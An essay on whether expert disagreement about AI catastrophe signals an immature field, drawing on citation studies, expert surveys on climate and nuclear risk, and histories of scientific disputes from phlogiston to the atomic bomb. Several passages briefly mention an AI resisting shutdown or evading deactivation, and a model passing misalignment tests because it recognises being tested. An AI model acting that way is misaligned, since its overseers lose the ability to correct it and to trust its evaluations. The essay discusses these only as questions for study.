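If Cole is right, a field's maturity is better judged by how much its researchers have settled than by how much they argue about new work. Superintelligence is far out on the research frontier, so it isn't surprising that AI researchers disagree about it. It would be more worrying if they couldn't name any findings about AI risk that are settled enough for a textbook.

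### Finding consensus in citations

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to tell when scientists have settled a question without asking any of them. The method also appears in a paper by adams and Light (2015), *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*. It works like this:

1. Search a database for papers on one question, such as whether ultraviolet light causes cancer.
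2. Sort the papers into overlapping periods of several years.
3. For each period, link every pair of papers in which one cites the other.
4. Use an algorithm to divide the papers into communities that mostly cite their own members.
5. Calculate the *modularity*, which is the share of links that fall within communities minus the share that would do so by chance.
6. Adjust the score for the number of papers, because modularity depends on the size of the network.
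7. Check whether the score falls and then stays low, which Shwed and Bearman take as a sign of consensus.

Suppose the papers form two communities of equal size, so that half of the links would fall within a community by chance. If 90% of the links do, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the field looks divided. If researchers later cite both sides freely and only 55% of the links fall within a community, the modularity drops to 0.05.

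Shwed and Bearman first tried this on questions that scientists had already settled, such as whether smoking or coffee causes cancer (only smoking does). They then applied it to the controversies over whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman 2012) describes three patterns. Climate researchers answered their early questions quickly and moved on to new ones, while smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning to old ones. Research on vaccines and autism followed a flat pattern, because scientists were responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. Evidently, a public controversy can continue without a matching division among scientists.

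In *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark point out a serious weakness in the method. The method treats a lack of citations as disagreement, although scientists also cite papers to criticize them. Two camps that attacked each other in every paper would share many citation links and could look like a single community. Shwed and Bearman reply that telling friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert judgement, which they designed the method to avoid.

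Modularity can also rise without disagreement. In two journals of HIV/AIDS research, it increased between 1988 and 2008, a period of rapid progress, according to *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*. It dropped sharply only when the journals began to label articles by discipline. The rise may reflect researchers splitting into specialities. The same could happen in AI, where safety researchers and other machine-learning researchers often work on different problems, so they might look divided even where they agree.

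### Comparing whole sciences

In *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) examined nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines and measured, among other things, how many references the papers shared. They chose papers published at almost the same time, so that shared references would reflect a common background rather than one author's influence on another. Agreement seemed to decline gradually from the physical sciences through biology to the social sciences.

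This need not contradict Cole, because authors cite settled knowledge as well as new research. Two physicists can build on the same earlier work and still disagree about what a new experiment means.

Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched nearly four million articles from 2000 to 2015 for sentences that cite other work and contain words such as "controversy", "contradict" or "no consensus". Some searches also required a nearby word such as "results" or "theory". The team tried 65 searches and checked about 50 sentences from each by hand, because words like "contrast" often don't indicate a dispute. They found the most disagreement in the social sciences and humanities, and the least in mathematics and computer science.

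By this measure, AI belongs to one of the parts of science with the least disagreement. But Lamers and colleagues grouped computer science with mathematics, where a proof usually settles a dispute, and their data end two years before Rahimi and LeCun argued about whether machine learning had become alchemy. Scientists also seldom criticize each other in print. Lamers and colleagues mention a study of over 750,000 references in an immunology journal, only about 2% of which were negative. A researcher with a p(doom) of 50% and one with 0.1% could write very similar papers on how to train a model.

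### Physicists and the meaning of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes how matter and light behave on the smallest scales, and few theories have passed as many tests. Physicists use a *wavefunction* to calculate how likely each possible result of a measurement is. They agree about how to do the calculations, but not about what the wavefunction is or what happens to it when somebody makes a measurement.

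In 2025 the journal Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers to ask what they thought, and also invited people at a conference. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality*, reports the answers of the 1,101 who replied. These were the most popular interpretations:

| Interpretation | Share | Rough description |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | A particle has definite properties only when someone measures them |
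| Epistemic | 17% | The wavefunction describes information, not the world itself |
| Many worlds | 15% | Every possible result happens, each in a different world |
| Pilot wave | 7% | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | The wavefunction sometimes settles into one state by itself |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics was correct, and the rest considered it adequate or useful. Even people who chose the same interpretation disagreed about what it meant. Among supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, 29% thought the wavefunction represents something real and 63% thought it only gives information about probabilities.

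The dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics has lasted about a century and shows no sign of ending. At a conference in 2011, 42% of 33 participants preferred the Copenhagen interpretation and 18% preferred many worlds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013). CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) finds a variety of views in every generation, so the dispute is not between older and younger physicists.

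The physicists who had studied the question most also gave different answers from their colleagues. Only 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations chose the Copenhagen interpretation, compared with almost half of the experimental physicists. AI safety researchers differ from other AI researchers in a similar way. In both fields, it is hard to tell whether the specialists differ because they know more or because they already had doubts when they chose the subject.

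Quantum mechanics shows that a science can be mature without consensus about its foundations. But its rival interpretations predict nearly the same results, so an engineer who designs computer chips can ignore the dispute. People who disagree about AI catastrophe expect different things to happen, so their disagreement may not be harmless in the way the quantum dispute is.

### Climate scientists and extreme outcomes

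Climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they are less sure by how much. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming that would follow a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith asked 16 leading American climate scientists to give probabilities for different values of climate sensitivity. They used *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from specialists where data are lacking. According to a draft report from the US Climate Change Science Program, CCSP (2008), such studies can capture the full range of opinion, whereas people in a group discussion may hold back extreme views.

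In 2010, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues published similar interviews with 14 climate scientists. For one moderate scenario, the scientists' middle estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ran from 0.8 to 1.8 °C. The highest estimate was little more than twice the lowest. Estimates of p(doom) are much further apart, but p(doom) is the probability of an extreme event, and estimates of such probabilities can differ far more than estimates of the size of a change, such as warming.

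Suppose one scientist's best estimate of climate sensitivity is 2.5 °C and another's is 3.5 °C. Both use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The first scientist should put the chance that climate sensitivity is above 6 °C at about 0.02%, and the second should put it at about 0.6%. The second probability is about 27 times the first, although their best estimates differ by only 1 °C.

The same effect could explain some of the spread in p(doom). Two experts who broadly agree about AI, and who both see catastrophe as an unlikely extreme, could easily give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more. But the effect can't explain the whole range. If one expert says 0.01% and another says 95%, and their bell curves have the same width, their best estimates must be more than five standard deviations apart. Those two experts would disagree widely about even the most likely outcome.

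Climate scientists also argue about whether such probabilities mean much. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues question whether probabilities can express everything climate scientists know. Narayanan and Kapoor have similar doubts about p(doom), but the climate example shows that these doubts also arise in fields with a good theory.

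### Experts on nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because it would be a catastrophe and its probability depends on people's decisions. Physicists worked out how the weapons function long ago, but estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war still "differ widely", as Scouras puts it in *Framing the Questions*.

In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar asked 132 security experts to estimate the chance of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" somewhere in the world within ten years. The median answer among the 85 who completed his questionnaire was 20%, but one person said 0% and four said 100% (*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, 2005). Estimates ranging from almost zero to almost one are therefore not peculiar to AI, since these experts disagreed as widely about a danger that had existed for about sixty years.

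Some of the survey's answers may have meant "I don't know". In its statistical tests of the survey, Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) highlights the large number of answers between 50% and 59%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, which could also explain some of the higher estimates of AI risk.

Lugar's experts agreed much more closely on how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. About 78% expected between two and five within ten years. Only North Korea could count as a new nuclear state in that period, and just eight of the 77 experts who answered had predicted fewer than two, so most were wrong. No nuclear attack took place either, although that proves wrong only the four people who were certain there would be one.

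In a more thorough study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045 (Williams, Karger and colleagues, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, 2024). The typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

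The spread within each group is easier to compare with AI if we ignore the most extreme answers and take the middle half:

| Question | Group | Middle half of the estimates | Highest divided by lowest | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | Nuclear experts | 1% to 18.5% | 18.5 | 1.3 |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | Superforecasters | 0.15% to 2.3% | 15 | 1.2 |
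| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.25% to 12% | 48 | 1.7 |

The AI experts disagreed more, by about 0.4 orders of magnitude. But human extinction is much further from anything that has happened than a war that kills ten million people, so we should expect estimates of it to vary more. The AI forecasts were also for a later date, and only 29 AI experts gave one. Allowing for these differences, AI experts don't seem to disagree much more than nuclear experts would about an equally remote event.

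### The same question about two dangers

The 2022 tournament provides a more direct comparison, because it asked about AI and nuclear weapons killing at least about a tenth of humanity by the same dates. The median forecasts were:

| By | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters on nuclear weapons | Ratio | AI experts | Superforecasters on AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
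| 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.9 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 |
| 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |

Nuclear experts gave about twice the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe for every date. AI experts gave 35 times the superforecasters' probability for 2030 and less than 6 times for 2100, so the two groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. Forecasters who share an understanding of a technology should agree most easily about the next few years.

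The ratio for 2030 exaggerates the disagreement a little, since both probabilities are tiny and differ by only about a third of a percentage point. There were also only 12 nuclear experts. Still, the pattern fits the tournament's other results. The two groups, which had no agreed theory of AI progress, expected AI to improve at different rates, and both underestimated its progress.

A sceptic could reasonably object that nuclear war is a bad example of a mature field. Williams and colleagues mention a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear experts gave a median of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, while 23 people without specialist training gave 30%. In the 2024 study, many participants would have raised their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe after an accidental nuclear explosion, but about 15% would have lowered it because they thought the accident might frighten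 governments into taking more care.

These are signs of weakness in the study of how governments behave, not in the physics of warheads.

### Which disagreements point to immaturity

The nuclear surveys suggest that experts in mature fields often disagree about unprecedented events almost as widely as AI experts do. The spread in AI experts' p(doom) estimates is therefore only weak evidence that their field is immature.

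Disagreement about how something works, or what it will do next week, is much stronger evidence that a field is immature. Physicists who disagree about whether the wavefunction is real still expect the same reading on the same instrument. If half of them expected a different reading, something would be badly wrong with physics. If such disagreement had a probability of 0.9 in an immature field and 0.1 in a mature one, observing it would raise the probability that a field is immature from 50% to 90%.

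The dispute about AI includes both kinds of disagreement. People who disagree about whether governments will step in after a smaller disaster are in much the same position as the nuclear experts. Some arguments about whether an AI "really" wants anything may resemble the quantum dispute, since two people can disagree about that and still expect the AI to behave the same way. But if one expects a future AI to resist being switched off and the other doesn't, they disagree about how the machine works.

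Field's survey showed that AI researchers disagree about this. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also gave very different chances that, by 2030, evaluators would find AI able to evade deactivation. Part of that gap may come from different expectations about how quickly AI will improve, but that is also a disagreement about the technology, and it concerns the near future.

For a field to be mature, its experts' predictions must come true as well as agree, as they do in physics. Kokotajlo's side and Kapoor and Narayanan's side found no strong disagreements about the next few years, but one of the predictions they shared failed within a year.

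Researchers could test the maturity of AI safety more directly than by asking about extinction. They could describe a planned training run to many specialists, ask each one separately how the finished model will behave when someone tries to correct it, and then train the model. If the answers varied widely, or if the specialists agreed and were wrong, that would be far better evidence of immaturity than the spread of p(doom) estimates.

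## How sciences came to agree

If AI experts disagree because their field is young, they should come to agree as it matures. Several older sciences did move from rival schools to broad agreement, and historians have dated the steps fairly closely. If a field is mature once it predicts reliably, these sciences sometimes reached consensus before they matured and sometimes after, and more than once their experts agreed on something false.

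### From alchemy to phlogiston

Alchemists disagreed about what things are made of. Some believed in Aristotle's four elements, others thought that metals consist of sulphur and mercury, and in the 16th century the physician Paracelsus added salt. They still had recipes that worked. For example, they could predict that if they put silver containing a little gold into nitric acid, the silver would dissolve and the gold would not. But none of the theories explained why, and predictions that lead would turn into gold always failed.

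By the 1770s most chemists accepted the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl's theory that anything that burns contains a substance called *phlogiston* and releases it in the fire. On this theory, a candle goes out in a closed jar because the air can't take any more phlogiston. A metal also loses phlogiston when it rusts or turns to powder in a furnace. Charcoal burns almost completely, so it must be full of phlogiston, and heating the powder (or *calx*) with charcoal should restore the metal, as it does in practice.

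This consensus was weaker than it looked. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, points out that Stahl, his French followers and the British chemists used the word "phlogiston" in very different ways. Some British chemists thought it was "inflammable air" (hydrogen), a gas they could collect and weigh, while others denied this. Similarly, people can quote the same p(doom) and mean different outcomes.

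Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Chemical Revolution*, describe a traditional view that chemistry was almost a century behind the other sciences at this stage. Chemists could predict what would burn and which powders would turn back into metal, but not how much anything would weigh afterwards.

### Lavoisier's scales

Metals get heavier when they turn to calx, which is odd if they are losing phlogiston. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier learned of this weight gain early in 1772. He then burned phosphorus and sulphur under glass and found that they gained weight while the volume of air shrank. He eventually concluded that burning substances absorb part of the air, which he named oxygen, rather than release phlogiston.

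The older theory still had successes. In 1783 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated lead calx in inflammable air, and the gas disappeared, apparently because the lead had absorbed the phlogiston it was missing. Lavoisier could explain this only after he learned that burning inflammable air produces water. He argued that the calx had given off oxygen, which combined with the gas to make water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so a few extra drops would have been easy to miss.

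In 1785 Lavoisier staged a public demonstration in which he passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings, collected the gas that came out, and showed that the weights before and after were equal. He announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen. The modern figure is about 0.888, so his was wrong from the second decimal place, but the demonstration convinced many of the chemists who watched.

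In France, 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's theory by 1789, and another 24 did so in the 1790s. Only six, or 8% of the total, held out. Kusch uses these counts, by the historian Carleton Perrin, against Hasok Chang, who thinks the change was neither quick nor unanimous. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, lists 24 chemists who rejected the new theory or accepted only parts of it. Kusch notes that three of them had died by 1786. But Chang is right that Lavoisier's theory had serious faults. Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen and expected chemists to extract it from hydrochloric acid, which has none. In 1784 Henry Cavendish, one of the best experimenters of the time, thought it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" whether Lavoisier's theory or the phlogiston theory was truer.

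Both historians can be right, because a chemist could accept oxygen and still doubt Lavoisier's claims about acids. Klein (2014) argues that chemists adopted the new system over some twenty years after 1789, partly because it made chemistry easier to teach and discuss.

In Germany the dispute centered on one experiment. Lavoisier had reported that mercury calx gives off oxygen when heated. German supporters of phlogiston said that fresh calx gives off none. When chemists in Berlin kept finding oxygen, the supporters said it came from water that the calx had absorbed. They proposed driving off all the water and then heating the calx again. But if any oxygen then appeared, they could say that the drying had failed.

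Sigismund Hermbstädt ended the deadlock in 1793. He used calx that his opponents had sent him, sent them some of his own to check, and did the experiment in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students. The oxygen released weighed as much as the calx had lost. The leading supporters of phlogiston protested at first but conceded within months.

### Fifty years without agreed atomic weights

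Chemists could now predict the weights of the substances a reaction used and produced, but they couldn't agree on the weights of atoms, because weighing substances couldn't show how many atoms of each element a molecule contained. For example, one gram of hydrogen combines with 8 grams of oxygen to make water. An oxygen atom therefore weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if a water molecule contains one of each, but 16 times as much if it contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom.

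In 1811 the Italian scientist Amedeo Avogadro tried to resolve the problem by proposing that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain the same number of molecules. Two litres of hydrogen and one litre of oxygen make two litres of steam, so if he was right, each oxygen molecule must supply two water molecules and therefore contain at least two atoms. Most chemists ignored his proposal for decades, partly because they saw no reason why identical atoms should stick together.

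The confusion became so bad that the German chemist August Kekulé could list 19 different formulas for acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. He organised a congress in Karlsruhe in September 1860, which about 140 chemists attended. Stanislao Cannizzaro argued there for Avogadro's idea. He took the volume that holds 2 grams of hydrogen gas and found how much oxygen the same volume of other gases contains. Steam and carbon monoxide contain 16 grams, and carbon dioxide contains 32. If an oxygen atom weighed 8, some gas should have contained 8 or 24 grams, but chemists never found one.

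The congress didn't settle the matter, but most chemists adopted Cannizzaro's weights in the following years. Dmitri Mendeleev, who had been at Karlsruhe, arranged the elements by atomic weight in 1869 and left gaps for unknown ones. He predicted that one of these would have an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of 5.5. Germanium, which filled that gap when it was discovered in 1886, has a weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. Here consensus came before the best predictions and made them possible, since it is hard to order the elements by weight while people disagree about the weights.

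### Electricity before and after Franklin

In the early 18th century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters, according to Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science*. Some experimenters thought rubbed objects give off a vapour that attracts things, and that repulsion is only a mechanical rebound. Others considered attraction and repulsion equally basic, and still others thought electricity was a fluid that runs through metal. Each theory explained the effects its supporters had studied most but could not easily explain the rest.

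Kuhn may exaggerate the confusion. In *Sparks and Lightning*, Gauvin writes that the French experimenter Jean-Antoine Nollet's theory of two opposing currents had wider support until 1752 than any earlier theory of electricity. But it couldn't explain the Leyden jar, a flask of water that stored electricity and gave a violent shock to anyone who touched its wire.

In 1747, Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar by proposing that electricity is a single fluid, which people can move but can't create or destroy. In his theory, a charged jar has too much fluid on the inside and too little on the outside, by exactly the same amount, and the shock comes when the two sides even out. Franklin also predicted that a tall metal rod would draw sparks from a thundercloud, and French experimenters confirmed this in May 1752. Nollet never accepted Franklin's theory, but Franklin wrote that Nollet lived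 to see himself "the last of his Sect" except for one pupil.

The new consensus didn't cover everything. Franklin couldn't explain why two objects that both lack fluid repel each other. *Franklin's Electrical Atmospheres* (1972) describes how some of his followers reinterpreted his ideas, and quotes his remark that they "may not always be orthodoxy with any body". In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two fluids instead of one. Electricians argued for years, but they soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two theories and carried on with their work, as physicists do today despite disagreeing about how to interpret quantum mechanics.

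In 1785 Charles-Augustin Coulomb measured the force between charged objects and found that doubling the distance between them cuts the force to a quarter. By then, researchers studying electricity had shared a theory for about 25 years without being able to predict the size of the force.

### Continental drift

Geology was a fairly mature science by the 1920s. Geologists could put layers of rock in order of age, and American scientists could precisely predict small differences in gravity across the United States. Yet most geologists, especially in America, were wrong about whether continents move.

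The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, as do many of their rocks and fossils. There were also signs that ice had once covered India, Australia and southern Africa while the northern continents were tropical, which made little sense if the continents had never moved. The American geologist R. T. Chamberlin objected in 1928 that to believe Wegener, "we must forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

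The usual explanation for why geologists rejected Wegener's theory is that he couldn't say what force moves a continent. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* calls this the most serious objection at the time. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, thinks the explanation is false, because geologists debated several possible mechanisms. Arthur Holmes proposed one that scientists now generally accept, in which slow currents in the hot rock below carry the continents along. Oreskes seems to have the better case, since the evidence that finally persuaded geologists showed that the sea floor moves without showing what moves it.

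Oreskes gives other reasons for the American reaction. Many Americans thought Wegener had started with a theory and then looked for evidence, which they considered bad science. Their gravity predictions also assumed that mountains stand high because the rock beneath them is less dense. Drifting continents would have squeezed the crust and made it thicker in some places, which conflicted with that assumption. Their theory had predicted gravity very well, so they kept it and became more confident in wrongly rejecting drift.

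In the 1950s British physicists measured the faint magnetism of old rocks, which records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they formed. Keith Runcorn at first thought that the magnetic poles had wandered while the continents stayed put. But rocks from Europe and North America gave different paths for the north pole, and the paths matched only if the continents had once been joined. Runcorn came to accept that the continents had moved, but most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to be impressed.

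The decisive test came from the sea floor. Harry Hess had suggested in 1960 that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. Scientists knew that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews combined these ideas to predict magnetic stripes on both sides of each ridge. Lawrence Morley independently had the same idea, but two journals rejected his paper. If the floor moves away from a ridge at 2 centimetres a year, rock from a reversal a million years ago should lie 20 kilometres from the ridge on each side.

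In 1966 Walter Pitman found almost perfectly symmetrical magnetic stripes in measurements from the ship Eltanin. Eos (2016) explains that the pattern also matched the dates of magnetic reversals in lava on land and the sequence in cores of ocean mud. Most American geologists changed their minds that winter. *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* (Science News, 2017) reports that the field was still split in April 1967 over whether the evidence amounted to proof. A few prominent Americans held out into the 1970s. The dispute lasted about 55 years, but it ended only three or four years after Vine and Matthews published a test that could settle it.

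### Doctors and bad air

In the mid-19th century most British doctors believed that *miasma*, foul air from rotting matter, caused cholera and many other diseases. The theory correctly predicted that dirty, smelly districts would have more cholera, but those districts usually had dirty water too. An official committee that studied the London epidemic of 1854 thought the infection could probably grow in either air or water, and wrote of a "rivalry of foulness" between them (quoted in Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, *A Rivalry of Foulness*, 1998).

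John Snow, a London doctor, had argued since 1849 that people catch cholera by swallowing something from the waste of other patients. He tested this in south London, where two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets, so that neighbours breathed the same air but drank different water. Over seven weeks in 1854, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the company that took its water from a sewage-polluted part of the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 houses supplied by the other, which drew its water upstream.

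Officials still hadn't accepted Snow's explanation when he died in 1858, according to *Death and miasma in Victorian London*. In the same year a terrible stench from the Thames persuaded Parliament to pay for new sewers. In 1866 cholera returned to a part of London that the sewers did not yet protect, which helped change official opinion. The mistaken belief in miasma had helped bring about sewers that protected people from cholera. But it had also done harm in the 1840s, when officials trying to get rid of smells flushed waste into the river that supplied drinking water.

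Many older doctors held on to the theory even then. They lost the argument once researchers could grow bacteria in the laboratory. Robert Koch developed pure cultures in the mid-1870s. Macmillan's *The Bacterial Revolution* reports that over the next twenty years, he and others identified the organisms that caused one disease after another. The cholera bacterium was identified in 1883, 34 years after Snow's first essay.

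### Maturity with and without consensus

Each combination of maturity and consensus has occurred at least once.

| | Most experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **The field predicted well** | Chemists on atomic weights, 1880 | Physicists on what quantum mechanics means, today |
| | American geologists on fixed continents, 1930 (wrongly) | Chemists on atomic weights, 1850 |
| **The field predicted poorly** | Chemists on phlogiston, 1770 (wrongly) | Alchemists on what metals are made of, 1600 |
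| | Doctors on miasma, 1850 (wrongly) | Electricians on the nature of electricity, 1740 |

Some of these placings are debatable. Geologists in 1930 made good predictions about gravity and rock layers, but they had no accepted explanation of how mountains form, because their theory of a cooling and shrinking Earth had recently collapsed. Someone who judges geology by its theory of the whole Earth would move it down a row. Chemists in 1850 agreed about almost everything they could weigh, though they disagreed about atoms. A field can evidently be mature on some questions and immature on others, as AI seems to be.

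Agreement among AI experts would therefore not be enough to show that their field had matured. The majority was wrong in three of the four examples in the middle column. Only the chemists of 1880 held a consensus that had survived a test it could easily have failed, when Mendeleev predicted the properties of elements that nobody had seen.

### What ended the disputes

| Dispute | Dates | Years | What did most to end it |
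|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston or oxygen | 1772 to about 1795 | about 20 | Weighing gases, and a test with the opponents' own materials |
| Atomic weights | 1811 to the 1860s | about 50 | Comparing equal volumes of many gases |
| Nollet or Franklin | 1747 to about 1760 | about 15 | The Leyden jar and the lightning experiment |
| Drifting or fixed continents | 1912 to 1967 | about 55 | A successful prediction of magnetic stripes |
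| Cholera from air or water | 1849 to 1883 | about 35 | The 1866 epidemic and pure cultures of bacteria |

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths are accepted mainly because their opponents die. These cases only partly support him. Richard Kirwan, who wrote the best-known defence of phlogiston in 1787, gave up the theory in 1791. Runcorn changed his mind because of his own measurements, and many American geologists changed theirs in a single winter. Even Priestley, who never gave up phlogiston, came to accept some of Lavoisier's ideas, and one of the first was the mistaken theory of acids.

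Evidence ended these disputes only when both sides trusted it. Kusch describes a problem that sociologists call the *experimenters' regress*. Each side judges an experiment by whether it gave the result their theory predicts, so the two sides can't agree on which experiments were done properly, and therefore can't agree on a theory. Hermbstädt avoided this problem by using his opponents' calx and inviting witnesses. The US Navy had paid for much of the survey work behind the magnetic data for military reasons, so nobody could suspect that the data had been collected to support continental drift.

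AI researchers face a similar problem when they test models for misalignment. If a model behaves well, a worried researcher can say that it recognized the test, just as the German chemists could always say that the calx was still damp. To solve this problem, the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a fair test, and perhaps each design half of it.

That could settle disputes about existing models, but it would do little to settle disputes about a future superintelligence. Geologists could test an idea about the distant past because the sea floor contained a record of it, but there is no such record of the future.

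### Disputes that never ended

Historians of science mostly write about disputes that somebody won, which makes agreement look more likely than it is. Suppose 100 fields start out with rival schools, and 30 reach a consensus within a century. If historians write mainly about those 30, their readers will conclude that sciences outgrow disagreement, although the other 70 were still divided after a century.

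Kuhn called the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and left open whether parts of social science had ever reached one. This matters for AI because many of the questions behind p(doom) belong to social science.

The same bias makes disputes look shorter than they are. The five disputes in the table lasted a median of about 35 years. If we add five that have been unresolved for a century, like the one about quantum mechanics, the median rises to more than 75 years.

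Selection also affects which dissenters people remember. Wegener and Snow are famous because they were right and most experts were wrong. Far more people have rejected the consensus of their day and been mistaken, but few historians write about them. Both Yudkowsky and LeCun could compare themselves to Wegener, but the comparison would not be evidence that either of them is right.

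## How experts judged dangerous technologies before they agreed

Except for the one over cholera, these scientific disputes could last for decades without endangering anyone. Experts who disagree about a weapon or a poison have less time. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares make two historical claims about dangerous technologies. The first is that "roughly 100 of 100" scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. The second is that an immature technology is usually safe. The first claim is probably true but less relevant to AI than it looks, and the second has serious exceptions.

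### What the bomb's makers agreed about

Yudkowsky and Soares cite no poll, and there may never have been one. The nearest thing is a secret ballot at the project's Chicago laboratory in July 1945. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reports how 150 scientists wanted the United States to use the bomb:

| Preferred use | Share |
|---|---|
| Whatever would make Japan surrender soonest at the least cost to American forces | 15% |
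| A military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| A demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 26% |
| A public demonstration, but no military use | 11% |
| No use in this war, and as much secrecy as possible | 2% |

These people knew as much as anyone about how the bomb worked, but they disagreed about what to do with it. Even the most popular answer was ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty island or a city.

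The ballot didn't ask about global catastrophe, and the hydrogen bomb was then only an idea. Other documents suggest that many of the scientists were thinking about disasters on that scale. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers warned of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Another Chicago group predicted in June 1945 that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The Soviet Union took four years. At Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs, Reines (1947) estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many bombs it would take to contaminate the world's air.

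So Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about what the scientists would have said. But their question assumes the war happens. The equivalent question about AI is whether a hostile superintelligence taking over the world would be a catastrophe, and LeCun and Yudkowsky might well agree about that too. A fairer comparison is with the questions physicists faced before they knew the answers, such as whether anyone could build a bomb.

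### From moonshine to a chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, gave a speech about splitting atoms. Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), says he dismissed hopes of getting power this way as "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a fuller and more careful wording, with limits that Nature left out. Rutherford was speaking only about "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge.

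He was right about the machines he had. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, but only one proton in 100 million split one. An experimenter firing protons of one million electronvolts each therefore got back about a six-millionth of the energy put in.

Other physicists disagreed about whether anyone would find a better way. Isidor Rabi of Columbia University sided with Rutherford, while Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley thought it was "purely a matter of marksmanship". Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. But the Soviet theorist Lev Landau had already recognized in 1934 that they needed a reaction that one neutron starts and that releases more neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist annoyed by Rutherford's speech, had the same idea and patented it. Badash and colleagues report that even Rutherford told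 a senior British defence official around 1930 that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Leo Szilard thought the splitting atoms very probably released neutrons of their own, which would make a bomb possible, and he wanted physicists to keep this secret. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that when Isidor Rabi passed this on to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

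Szilard thought he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. *Fermi and Szilard* quotes Szilard's later recollection that they rarely disagreed about science but always disagreed about how to act on it. Two people can therefore argue fiercely about a danger even when they roughly agree on how likely it is.

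Physicists could at least test the scientific question cheaply. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn used a gram of radium, rented with money Szilard had borrowed, and saw the neutrons from fission in a single afternoon. The dispute then moved to whether a bomb was practical. Bohr argued that April that it would take "the entire efforts of a country", and the British government's chief scientific adviser thought nobody could make one. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb needed a few kilograms of the rare form of uranium, not tons.

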